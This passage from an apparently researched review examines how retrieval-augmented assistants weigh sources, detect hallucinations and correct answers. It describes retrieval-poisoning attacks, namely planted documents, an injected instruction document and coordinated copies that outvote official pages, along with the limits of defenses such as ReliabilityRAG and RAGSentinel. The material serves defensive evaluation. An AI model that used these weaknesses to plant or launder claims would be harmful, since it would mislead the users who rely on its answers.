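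The hardest test had nine sources. Honest sources gave correct information 90% of the time and hostile ones 10%. The table shows the share of questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries. The last column shows the results of a vote that uses the sources' true reliabilities.

| Hostile sources | Majority vote | RA-RAG | True reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
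| 1 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.686 | 0.715 | 0.718 |
| 5 | 0.554 | 0.670 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.312 | 0.552 | 0.555 |

Although RA-RAG starts from a majority vote, it did nearly as well as the vote that used the sources' true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were hostile. The hostile sources were not coordinated. Their wrong answers were chosen independently from nine options, so they seldom matched, while honest sources agreed on the correct answer.

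Seven sources that told the same lie would probably defeat the method. On an average question, about 3.8 of them would give the lie, while about 1.5 of all the sources, hostile or honest, would give the correct answer. The lie would win the first vote, and RA-RAG would then rate the hostile sources as reliable and the honest ones as unreliable. Hwang and colleagues built every source separately, so they didn't test this case or copying between sources.

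Copying would matter in the appeal example even if RA-RAG had estimated every source's reliability correctly. With two possible answers, its formula gives each unofficial page a weight of 0.4 and the official page 0.9. Together, the three unofficial pages outweigh the official one, 1.2 to 0.9. If the system first merges those three into one source, the official page outweighs it, 0.9 to 0.4.

The team also used news coverage to estimate the share of true statements from two politicians and a social media account. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, while fact-checkers' figures were 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. News outlets had covered many of these statements. Few sites mention a local appeal deadline, so cross-checking one relies on much less evidence.

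### Spreading trust between documents

Li and Chen's system, TrustPropRAG, starts from human feedback on some of the documents and spreads it to the others. It gives each document a trust score τ between 0 and 1 and chooses the scores that minimize the sum of these penalties:

- (τ_i − τ_j)² for two documents that support each other or come from the same source
- (τ_i + τ_j − 1)² for two documents that contradict each other
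- (τ_i − y_i)² for a document with feedback, where y_i is close to 1 if the feedback is good and close to 0 if it is bad

The system also weights the first two penalties by how confident it is in the relation.

In the appeal case, pages A, B and C support one another and contradict page D. Without feedback, the total penalty is zero whenever the copies share one score and page D gets 1 minus that score, so the relations alone can't determine which side is right. The starting scores favor the copies, because the software gives a document a higher starting score the more support it has from other documents.

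One piece of feedback can determine the scores of all four pages. If a caseworker marks page D as reliable with a target of 0.95, the best solution gives page D a score of 0.95 and the other three pages 0.05. Marking page A as reliable instead would reverse these scores, so one mistaken label could make all four wrong.

In tests on three sets of questions, with feedback on 30% of the documents, the share of answers containing the correct text was 0.03 to 0.11 higher than with the best alternative. Half of the questions had fabricated documents that contradicted the truth. Two of the datasets lacked source information, so the team invented source groups that never mixed true documents with false ones, which made it easier to spread trust correctly. In a test on these two datasets, the share of correct answers was 0.49 with the groups and 0.44 without them. Using the feedback without spreading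 it gave only 0.36, so the relations between documents helped.

### Why a verdict works better than a citation graph

Sometimes the pages show that they share an origin. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models take this into account. It contains 100 scenarios about fictional subjects, each with five pages that make the same claim and ultimately depend on one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. For 96 scenarios, a matched control supports the same claim with at least two independent primary records.

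Seven of the twelve models presented 29 to 96% of the weak claims as established facts. The other five did so for 0 to 5% while accepting 79 to 100% of the controls, so they were not cautious about everything.

A second test used neutral wording on every page and changed only the citations, so the pages traced back to either one origin or two independent ones. The table shows how often seven of the models called the claim established in each test.

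| Model | Weak origin | Control | Neutral wording, one origin | Neutral wording, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

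Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers decisively when the citations changed. Haiku and Sonnet had done well in the main test because they reacted to the weak page's text, so they would offer little protection against a weak page that sounds confident, such as page A.

Jiao and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini, the worst performer, different kinds of help on 30 scenarios. It still presented 22 weak claims as established when given the full citation graph, six when given a list of the pages where the citation chains ended, and none when given a verdict on the type of source behind the claim.

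To use the graph, a model has to trace each page to its origin, recognize that five pages amount to one guess, and answer less confidently. A model given a verdict only has to do the last step. A separate test suggests that models often get the first two steps right but fail at the last. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognized 97 of the 100 weak cases. When it wrote a summary and then answered from that summary alone, it presented 76 of the claims as established. Attaching its own verdict to the summary reduced that number to three.

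The same approach lets a strong model judge the sources once for several cheaper ones. Four OpenAI models received a summary and a verdict from Claude Opus 4.8, but not the pages themselves. They presented none of the 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 controls. But they also followed wrong verdicts. When a deliberately weak judge mistook weak origins for independent sources, the four models presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases.

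The verdict therefore needs its own accuracy test and its own entry in the provenance record. In the appeal case, the verdict could be that the three unofficial pages have one origin, and the combination rule would then count them once. Reaching that verdict may be harder in practice than in *LaunderBench*, where every page shows what it cites. Real copies often don't link to the original, so a system has to infer the connection from dates and similar wording.

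### Planted documents

An attacker may try to make a model give a particular answer by adding documents to a collection or publishing pages that a search will find. Two recent defenses look for a consistent majority among the retrieved documents and discard the rest.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each document separately. An entailment model then compares every pair of answers and marks contradictions. The model gives its final answer from the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets tie for largest, the method uses the one with higher-ranked documents, because attackers find it harder to reach the top of the search results.

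This version of the method uses search rank only to break ties. Pages A, B and C form a consistent set of three, and page D forms a set of one, so the method would choose 30 days even if the search engine ranked the official page first. If the system merged the copies beforehand, each set would contain one page, and rank would decide between them.

For long lists, ReliabilityRAG instead draws small groups of documents at random, choosing reliable ones more often, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers among the groups. Here the weights influence the whole process. In the tests, each document had 90% of the weight of the one ranked above it.

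Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a planted document shrinks toward zero as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction test makes few errors. With ten documents, two of them planted, the test would have to find false contradictions in fewer than one in 16 pairs of honest answers. The team's entailment model was about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores give little reason for confidence that the test meets this condition, though they can't settle the question because the benchmarks contain other kinds of text. The proof also covers only a "large enough" number of documents, which may be more than ten.

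In tests, ReliabilityRAG prevented most of the accuracy loss caused by placing one document with instructions aimed at the model among ten retrieved documents. When that document ranked last, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on NQ fell from 58.4% to 9.6% without the defense, but only from 60.2% to 59.0% with it. When the document ranked first, accuracy was 37.4% without the defense and 57.0% with it.

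*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares internal activations instead of answers. A separate small model, the encoder, processes the question alone and then with each document. RAGSentinel measures how each document shifts the encoder's activations, removes the part of the shift common to all documents, and finds a central point that a minority of outliers can't move far. It then keeps the documents closest to the majority, up to half of the total.

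The guarantee holds only if planted documents are in the minority, honest documents shift the activations in similar ways, and every planted document differs enough from every honest one. Quan and colleagues don't claim that all false documents meet the last condition, and an operator can't check it for a live question without already knowing which documents are planted.

When one of ten documents was planted, attacks succeeded in 24 to 65% of cases without a defense and in 3 to 11% with RAGSentinel. The tests covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three question sets and three types of attack. The defense also discards useful documents. When there was no attack, it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.76 to 0.61 on one question set and from 0.86 to 0.72 on another.

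Protection failed before planted documents made up half of the total. With four or more among ten, the attacker's answer was more common than the correct one. This is likely because, in one mathematical condition, the allowance for differences among honest documents grows with k / (k − 2k′), where k′ of the *k* documents are planted. This factor is 1.25 when one document in ten is planted and 5 when four are. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker has no access to the encoder, and Quan and colleagues leave the case of direct access open.

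Both proofs count a document as honest if the attacker hasn't tampered with it, even if it is outdated, so neither guarantee ensures that an answer is true. On the appeal question, nobody has planted any documents, but RAGSentinel would probably still discard the official page as the outlier.

Majority methods are also vulnerable to someone who can publish many pages. Merging copies makes an attack harder, but tests by Metales and colleagues show that rewrites with invented details often go undetected. Giving the official page more weight offers limited protection. If its assumed accuracy were raised from 95% to 99%, it would take six apparently independent pages to outvote it, rather than four. An office could cap the combined weight of all unverified pages so that no number of them could overrule its own page. But the system would then repeat the office's mistake whenever that page was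 out of date and the others were right.

According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models adopt an outside error more often if it matches an answer they already find plausible. If a model already finds 30 days plausible but not 45, a planted page that gives 30 would be more dangerous. Tests that use arbitrary wrong answers may therefore make a defense look more effective than it is.

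### Do models respond to source labels?

Some systems label each piece of text with its source and rely on the model to do part of the weighing. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested this on 450 tasks in which a model chooses its next action, such as which tool to use. They added a statement to the prompt and varied only whether it was labeled as coming from a trusted or an untrusted source.

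Across five open models, changing the label altered the action in 5.4% of cases when the statement conflicted with the correct action and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. These rates come from tasks built to contain conflicting information, so they don't show how often labels matter in ordinary use.

The models took the labels into account, but not fully. They made errors in 6.7% of cases without the added statement. A conflicting statement raised this to 12.2% with the trusted label and 9.5% with the untrusted one. The prompts also contained an explicit rule about which sources the model could rely on, and without it the error rate for untrusted statements was 14.9%. Most of the rule's benefit came from two models. The rule cut errors from 20.8% to 2.7% for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B but made no clear difference for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

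The labels in this experiment were ordinary text in the prompt, so a retrieved page could contain a similar label. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models weigh evidence differently depending on its claimed source, even when the claim is unverified. A system that relies on labels therefore has to assign them from its own retrieval log and keep them separate from the page text. Removing untrusted pages before the model reads them is safer still, since a label alone did not stop them from influencing the answer.

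## How often do trust scores raise false alarms and miss errors?

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when few answers are wrong. Suppose the benefits office's assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong, and its trust score flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The score catches 400 of the 500 errors and misses 100. It also flags 950 of the 9,500 right answers, so only 400 of its 1,350 alarms, or about 30%, are for wrong answers.

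The table applies the same detector to 10,000 answers at three error rates.

| Answers that are wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 800 | 67% |
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 990 | 7% |

The ratio of real to false alarms is a product of two ratios:

real alarms / false alarms = (wrong answers / right answers) × (share of wrong answers flagged / share of right answers flagged)

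The first ratio depends on the model's error rate, and the second depends on the detector and is 8 in this example. At a 5% error rate, the first ratio is 1/19, and multiplying it by 8 gives 8 real alarms for every 19 false ones. At a 1% error rate, it is 1/99, which gives 8 real alarms for every 99 false ones.

A better model therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, even though the detector hasn't changed. The office still benefits, because missed errors fall from 100 to 20. But a caseworker who finds one real error in every 13 alarms may stop checking carefully. The detector's ratio can also get worse, since a strong model may repeat its remaining errors every time. For half the alarms to be real at a 1% error rate, a score that catches 80% of errors could flag no more than 0.8% of right answers.

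### Why AUROC hides the problem

AUROC compares one right answer with one wrong answer at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each and would be the same in all three rows of the table. It also summarizes every possible threshold, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate at any one of them.

A rough conversion is possible if the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width. The table shows what catching 80% of errors would require under that assumption.

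| AUROC | Right answers flagged | Alarms real at 5% errors | Alarms real at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 54% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 20% | 5% |

Under this assumption, the detector in the opening example would have an AUROC of about 0.93, which few detectors in published tests reach. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so the conversion is only a guide.

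*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a prototype assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device and answers from medical guidelines. Ren tested whether the similarity between a question and a retrieved passage could show which passages were worth using. The similarity score separated relevant from irrelevant passages moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.72. Only about 20% of the passages met a stricter standard of being complete and specific. A loose cutoff on the score kept 90% of those passages, but 74% of everything it kept fell short of the standard. The tightest cutoff discarded three-quarters of the passages that met the standard, and 59% of what it kept still fell short.

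Ren cites a rule of thumb that a score needs an AUROC of roughly 0.80 before a cutoff is usable. No fixed AUROC can guarantee a usable cutoff, because the result also depends on how rare the errors are. AUROC also varies with what the score is used to predict. The same similarity score was moderately good at finding relevant passages, but in a test with 300 questions and a different model, it had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, at predicting whether retrieval would improve the answer.

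### Results across different tasks

In OpenHalDet, the broadest comparison, Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Every detector scored the same answers, which came mainly from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer correct, hallucinated or an abstention by comparing it with reference answers, and the team excluded the abstentions. The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B.

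| Task | Stated confidence | SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | Trained classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Answering from retrieved text | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Summarization | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Math | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Programming | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
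| Choosing and calling tools | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

No detector works equally well on every task. SelfCheckGPT detects errors well in math answers but performs close to chance on programs. The classifier does best in every row, but it was trained on labeled answers to the same kinds of question. Token probabilities from a single answer match or beat SelfCheckGPT, which needs five extra answers, in most rows.

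Semantic entropy does much worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in its original ones, especially on math. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, and the math answers were full worked solutions, so two correct solutions with different steps may have ended up in separate groups.

The labels may be least reliable for programs, because GPT-4o-mini judged the programs by reading them, even though the team could have run tests. None of the more than 500 AUROC values listed by task is below 0.5, although many are barely above it. Some scores that weak should fall below 0.5 by chance, so the team may have reversed scores that ranked wrong answers above correct ones. An operator would need labeled answers to do the same.

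### When easy and hard questions are mixed

Scores from semantic entropy and at least one other of HalluScan's six detectors pointed the wrong way. Cherif disclosed reversing the scores of semantic entropy and two other detectors. One of those two, which checked claims against retrieved evidence, had an AUROC of 0.454 after the reversal and would have had 0.546 without it.

A larger problem is that the test mixed three question sets with very different error rates. The 600 answers came from four small models and were apparently labeled by matching them to reference answers. The models were wrong on 93% of questions about common misconceptions, 74% of real search queries and 2.5% of multiple-choice science questions. The best detector asked the model to rate its own answer and reached an AUROC of 0.69 over all 600. A score that only identified a question's set, and ranked the sets by error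 rate, would reach 0.91 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones within any set. On the search queries alone, the best detector's AUROC was 0.56.

Cherif also set thresholds on one set of questions and applied them to another, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of errors caught. Thresholds from the misconception questions averaged an F1 of 0.82 on the search queries but only 0.06 on the science questions. Flagging every answer to the search queries would give a slightly higher F1 of 0.85, because so many of those answers were wrong.

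*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier built from decision trees to combine 31 measurements of uncertainty into one score. The measurements included semantic entropy and agreement between answers to rephrased questions, and each question took 28 to 30 runs of Mistral-7B. The score's AUROC averaged 0.81 over seven sets of questions, and the best run, which used a different tree-based classifier, reached 0.82. Semantic entropy alone reached 0.60, but this compares an untrained score with a trained one.

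When the team trained and tested the classifier on each set separately, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 on yes-or-no questions to 0.75 on common misconceptions. Error rates in the seven sets ran from 27% to 85%. Ranking answers only by the error rate of their set would give an AUROC of about 0.78 on this mixture, nearly as high as BEACON's 0.81. It isn't clear how much of BEACON's result comes from recognizing the type of question. The team rescaled the measurements within each set, which should hide some of the differences between sets, and the separate classifiers had less training data. Still, an office whose questions are all of one type should expect results closer to those of the separate classifiers.

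The correctness labels add more uncertainty. Bera and colleagues counted an answer as correct if software rated its text similar enough to a reference answer. "You have 30 days to appeal" and "You have 60 days to appeal" are nearly the same text, so this method could easily mark the wrong deadline as correct.

By these labels, 61% of the answers were wrong. BEACON flagged 88% of the wrong answers, and 75% of all the answers it flagged were wrong. These figures imply that it also flagged about 45% of the right answers. If the office used a detector that flagged wrong and right answers at these same rates, and only 5% of the office's answers were wrong, about 9% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

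### Scoring each field of a form

Many businesses use models to turn documents into forms with named fields, such as the date and amount of an invoice. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) presents CONSTRUCT, a method that scores both the whole form and each field. It makes five calls to a judge model rather than comparing repeated answers. The judge reads the original document and the completed form. It rates the whole form in one call, rates every field in two, and lists suspect fields before rating the whole form in the other two.

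The software then averages the results. Before it does so, it converts each set of field ratings into a rating for the whole form with a harmonic mean:

form score = n / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/S_n)

where S_i is the rating of field *i* and *n* is the number of fields. If three fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.73 but the harmonic mean is 0.17. That suits a form in which one wrong field is enough to cause harm.

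The share of alarms that point to actual errors also depends on whether a detector scores single fields or whole forms, because errors are rarer among fields. On a dataset with 56 possible kinds of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but completed only 46% of forms without a mistake. If a detector caught 80% of errors and flagged 10% of correct items, about 15% of its alarms on fields would be real, compared with 90% of its alarms on forms.

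Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on forms from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, across four datasets, with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. CONSTRUCT had a higher AUROC than an ordinary judge prompt for every model and dataset. It also beat token probabilities wherever they were available, but they were not available for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Both researchers work at Cleanlab and report that finance and insurance companies they worked with use the method, so independent tests would be valuable.

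The pair suggest that companies can review 1 to 5% of cases by hand and reliably automate the rest. Their benchmark doesn't support reviewing so few. In the best result, from Gemini 3 Pro on data tables, 23% of forms contained an error. Even if a perfect score sent reviewers 5% of the forms, all with errors, 18% of all forms would still contain errors. Customers' documents may be easier than those in the benchmark.

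The team found label mistakes in every public dataset of this kind that it examined. In one, the supposedly correct form listed an exam date as a date of birth. A model that rightly left the birth date blank would be marked wrong, and a high trust score for its answer would count as a missed error. The team therefore corrected two of its datasets and wrote the other two itself.

### Sorting the alarms in a medical audit

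A detector can also flag answers for faults that the operator doesn't count as errors. Ren gave three models the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions about maternal and newborn health and tried three prompts with each model. A specialized detector, Lynx-70B, passed or failed every answer, and GPT-5 then sorted the failed answers by cause. A failed answer counted as a hallucination only if it contradicted the passages or made claims they didn't support. Omissions and refusals didn't count, because an answer that leaves something out may be unhelpful without stating anything false.

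The table covers four of the nine combinations. Its last column leaves out a group of unclear cases that Ren describes as small.

| Model and prompt | Contradictions | Unsupported claims | Omissions | Refusals | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, original prompt | 51 | 28 | 63 | 27 | 47% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, revised prompt | 44 | 55 | 26 | 7 | 75% |
| Gemma 3n E4B, revised prompt | 88 | 105 | 30 | 103 | 59% |
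| Qwen3.5-397B, revised prompt | 21 | 90 | 8 | 0 | 93% |

The paper's text reports a precision of 0.36 to 0.57 for Lynx across the nine combinations, but the counts give 0.47 to 0.93. Unclear cases could explain the difference only if there were many of them. In either range, Lynx's precision was low enough for some models that it needed the second check.

The first two rows use the same detector, but precision was higher with the revised prompt, which told Gemma 4 to give practical guidance before referring a patient elsewhere. Refusals and omissions became rarer and unsupported claims nearly doubled, so a larger share of the alarms were real. The answers became somewhat less faithful to the guidelines, with the hallucination rate rising from 2.6% to 3.3%.

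A second check can remove false alarms but can't recover errors that the first detector missed. In the opening example, suppose a second model keeps 90% of the 400 real alarms and 20% of the 950 false ones. That leaves 360 real and 190 false alarms, so 65% of the alarms are real instead of 30%. Missed errors rise from 100 to 140.

The number of hallucinations Lynx missed is unknown, but the only measurement suggests it missed many, although Ren says it catches almost everything. For each combination of model and prompt, GPT-5 reviewed 50 answers that Lynx had passed, and Ren used the results to estimate the total hallucination rate. For Gemma 4 with the revised prompt, the estimate was 23%, seven times the 3.3% found among the alarms. For Qwen with the third prompt, the estimate was 96%, compared with 1% among the alarms.

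Ren considers these estimates unreliable because GPT-5 counted any detail missing from the three supplied passages as unsupported, which penalizes long answers even when medically sound. This is a good reason to doubt the 96%, and some reason to doubt the lower rates, since the same standard was used to decide which alarms were real. Nobody with clinical training checked the sorting. Ren also traced 16 of the failures to contradictions within the guidelines, which improving the model would not fix.

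### Why published figures can't be ranked

Semantic entropy's performance varies widely with the test setting. Its average AUROC was 0.79 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, but 0.60 in BEACON's and between 0.51 and 0.67 in Li and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B. These differences are as large as many of the gaps between rival methods, so a detector that scores 0.75 in one paper may be no better than one that scores 0.65 in another.

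Results depend partly on the error rate, which directly changes precision and F1, and also changes AUROC when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Model strength matters because a weak model that guesses gives inconsistent answers, which a consistency signal can detect. Longer answers contain more claims, so they have more chances to include an error, and it is harder to decide whether two samples agree.

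The most neglected difference between studies may be how they label answers as right or wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong and a labeling model wrongly rejects 5% of the right ones. It would label 495 right answers as wrong, along with at most 100 that are actually wrong, so over 80% of the answers labeled wrong would be right. A perfect detector tested against these labels would appear to miss most errors.

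Overall agreement with human labels is a poor check on a labeling model. Ren compared several judges with physicians who had decided whether medical answers met particular criteria. The judge Ren chose agreed with the physicians' consensus 82% of the time, but a judge that approved everything would have agreed 85% of the time. Ren's choice was still sensible, because the chosen judge identified 68% of the criteria the physicians had marked as unmet, and one that approved everything would have identified none.

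### What to measure on live traffic

Published tests can help an operator choose which detectors to try. To learn how often its own system fails, the office needs answers from its own users, labeled by staff who know the rules. Four figures matter most:

- the share of all answers that are wrong
- the share of alarms that are real
- the share of unflagged answers that are wrong
- the number of alarms per day, which determines how many caseworkers the office needs

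The third is the easiest to neglect because staff normally see only flagged answers. An office that checks only those answers can measure its false alarms but not how many errors it misses.

Checking a random sample from each group gives a rough estimate. In the opening example, suppose staff check 300 of the 1,350 alarms and 600 of the 8,650 unflagged answers. They should expect to find about 89 real alarms and seven missed errors. Because seven is so few, the total number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 210, and the share of errors caught could be anywhere from 66% to 91%.

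The office should also calculate the figures separately for important types of question. An assistant that answers thousands of questions about opening hours correctly will have a low overall error rate even if it often gets appeal deadlines wrong. A new model or prompt can change both the error rate and the kinds of error, so staff need to draw a fresh sample after each change.

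## What can be done after an alarm, and does it repair the answer?

An alarm signals that an answer may be wrong but doesn't identify the fault, and a corrective action helps only if it suits the fault. For example, if the model has learned the wrong appeal deadline, drawing more samples is unlikely to correct it, but checking the office's page would. The table lists the main actions.

| Action | Fault it can fix | What it needs |
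|---|---|---|
| Sample again | A random slip that most samples don't repeat | More runs of the model |
| Search again | Missing, outdated or copied sources | A better query or a list of trusted sites |
| Revise against evidence | A claim that contradicts a good source or goes beyond it | A reliable source that covers the claim |
| Use a stronger model | A reasoning error or a gap in the first model's knowledge | A model that is more accurate on such questions |
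| Ask the user | An unclear question | A user who knows the missing detail |
| Pass to a person | Conflicting sources or an unusual case | Trained staff with time and access to the evidence |
| Decline | None, but the wrong answer doesn't reach the user | Somewhere else for the user to turn |

The consistency and provenance signals together narrow down the choice.

| Samples | Sources | Sensible action |
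|---|---|---|
| Disagree | A good source answers the question | Revise against that source |
| Agree | A good source contradicts them | Revise against that source |
| Agree | No source | Search, or ask a model with different training |
| Disagree | No source | Ask the user if the question is unclear, otherwise search, then decline |
| Agree or disagree | Good sources conflict | Pass to a person |

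A single trust score isn't enough to choose a correction. Under the averaging rule, an answer with a consistency signal of 1 and a provenance signal of 0 scores 0.5, and so does an answer with signals of 0.2 and 0.8. The first answer needs a source, while the second already has a good one and should be revised to match it. The trigger therefore needs both signals as well as their average.

Disagreement can also mean that the question has more than one right answer. If one benefit has a 30-day deadline and another has 60, the assistant should ask the claimant which benefit she means.

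Corrective retrieval, a 2024 technique, was an early form of such routing. A small model grades the retrieved documents. The system answers from them if the grades are good, searches the web if they are poor, and uses both sources if they are unclear. The grades measure relevance, so a page that is relevant but wrong, like page A, would pass.

### Can a model correct itself?

The simplest action is to ask the same model to check its answer without new evidence, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. Its repair rate is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and its spoilage rate is the share of right answers it makes wrong.

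In chain-of-verification, an influential 2023 design, a model writes questions about its draft and answers them separately, so that the draft's wording influences the answers less. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the answers still come from the same memory. The value of any revision depends on what information the second pass has that the first lacked.

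In early tests that a team led by Jie Huang published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school math problems at first but only 183 after reviewing its work. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that these totals don't determine the repair rate. GPT-4 may have repaired none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17. When Huang's team let it revise only its wrong answers, it repaired four of the nine, so even a perfect alarm would have left five errors.

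Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on reading questions, school math and questions about cause and effect. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. On the reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy still fell because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so the 5% came to 159 answers and the 35% to only 122.

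Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on math rose by 25.5 percentage points after a second pass, which corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones. But it had solved only 17% of the problems at first, far fewer than it usually solves when it writes out its reasoning. The second pass may have helped mainly by giving it another chance to work through the problems.

Newer models do better when they can check their own answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. The table converts the paper's figures, which are shares of all questions, into repair and spoilage rates.

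| Model | Puzzles repaired | Puzzles spoiled | Exam answers repaired | Exam answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | under 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58% | under 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for puzzles, 2.5 for the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On the exam, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy still rose slightly, because they had so few right answers to begin with. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. An appeal deadline is more like an exam question than a puzzle, because the model can't check "30 days" by reasoning.

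A stronger model's remaining errors may also be harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5 had repaired 68% of its errors after three rounds of review, while DeepSeek stayed at 20% after the first round.

### How to word the request

Zhang also compared five ways of asking 11 models to revise their answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, and prompts that pushed harder for a change added more newly wrong answers than newly corrected ones.

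*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found a similar effect in small tests with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2. The models abandoned right answers when told that they had judged a case incorrectly, but abandoned none when the feedback only criticized their reasoning. Because some alarms are false, a system should ask the model to check a particular claim rather than tell it that the claim is wrong.

Presenting the answer to the model as someone else's may also help. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model does not correct its own statement that 1 + 1 is 3, but corrects the same statement when it appears in the user's message.

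Asking a model to revise only the answers that trigger an alarm can limit how many correct answers it makes wrong, but it doesn't make the model better at fixing errors. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a detector flagged suspect steps in math solutions, and software asked the model to reconsider them. The model repaired at most 11.8% of the real errors, though with most wordings of the request it left every correct step unchanged.

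Detecting a wrong answer also doesn't establish whether revision will fix it. Zhang trained a rule to decide from the first answer whether to revise. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the rule. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on cause and effect, revising every time raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the rule brought no gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because it isn't clear from the records that every rule was tested on new questions.

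### What outside help adds

Evidence from outside the model gives the second pass new information. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared RARR, which looks up evidence for each claim and edits the unsupported ones, with chain-of-verification, in which the model checks its answer using its own questions. In tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RARR repaired 47.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of right ones, while chain-of-verification repaired 40.8% and spoiled 7.5%. On graduate-level science questions, however, RARR repaired no more answers than chain-of-verification did.

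Feedback works particularly well when a program can test the answer. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated logic problems into code for a solver and revised the code using the solver's feedback, which raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. Models differ widely in how well they use feedback. In *CCTU* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 65% of its tool-use errors after detailed feedback, while OpenAI's o3 fixed 19%. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that whether to repair faulty code or sample a new version depends on the model.

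A second model helps only if it is better at the task. Reitich gave Mistral's worked solutions for 500 arithmetic problems to Llama 3.2. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. An operator should therefore compare the models on its own questions before letting one correct the other.

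Revising an answer against evidence can fail because the checker is wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim against medical guidelines and rewrites the ones it rejects. Of 59 false claims, the system corrected 38, narrowed eight and made four worse. It also turned 15 correct claims into errors because the checker had wrongly rejected them. By the paper's count, only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, so the system worked well overall. But of the 76 rejected claims left in the final answers, 27 were originally correct.

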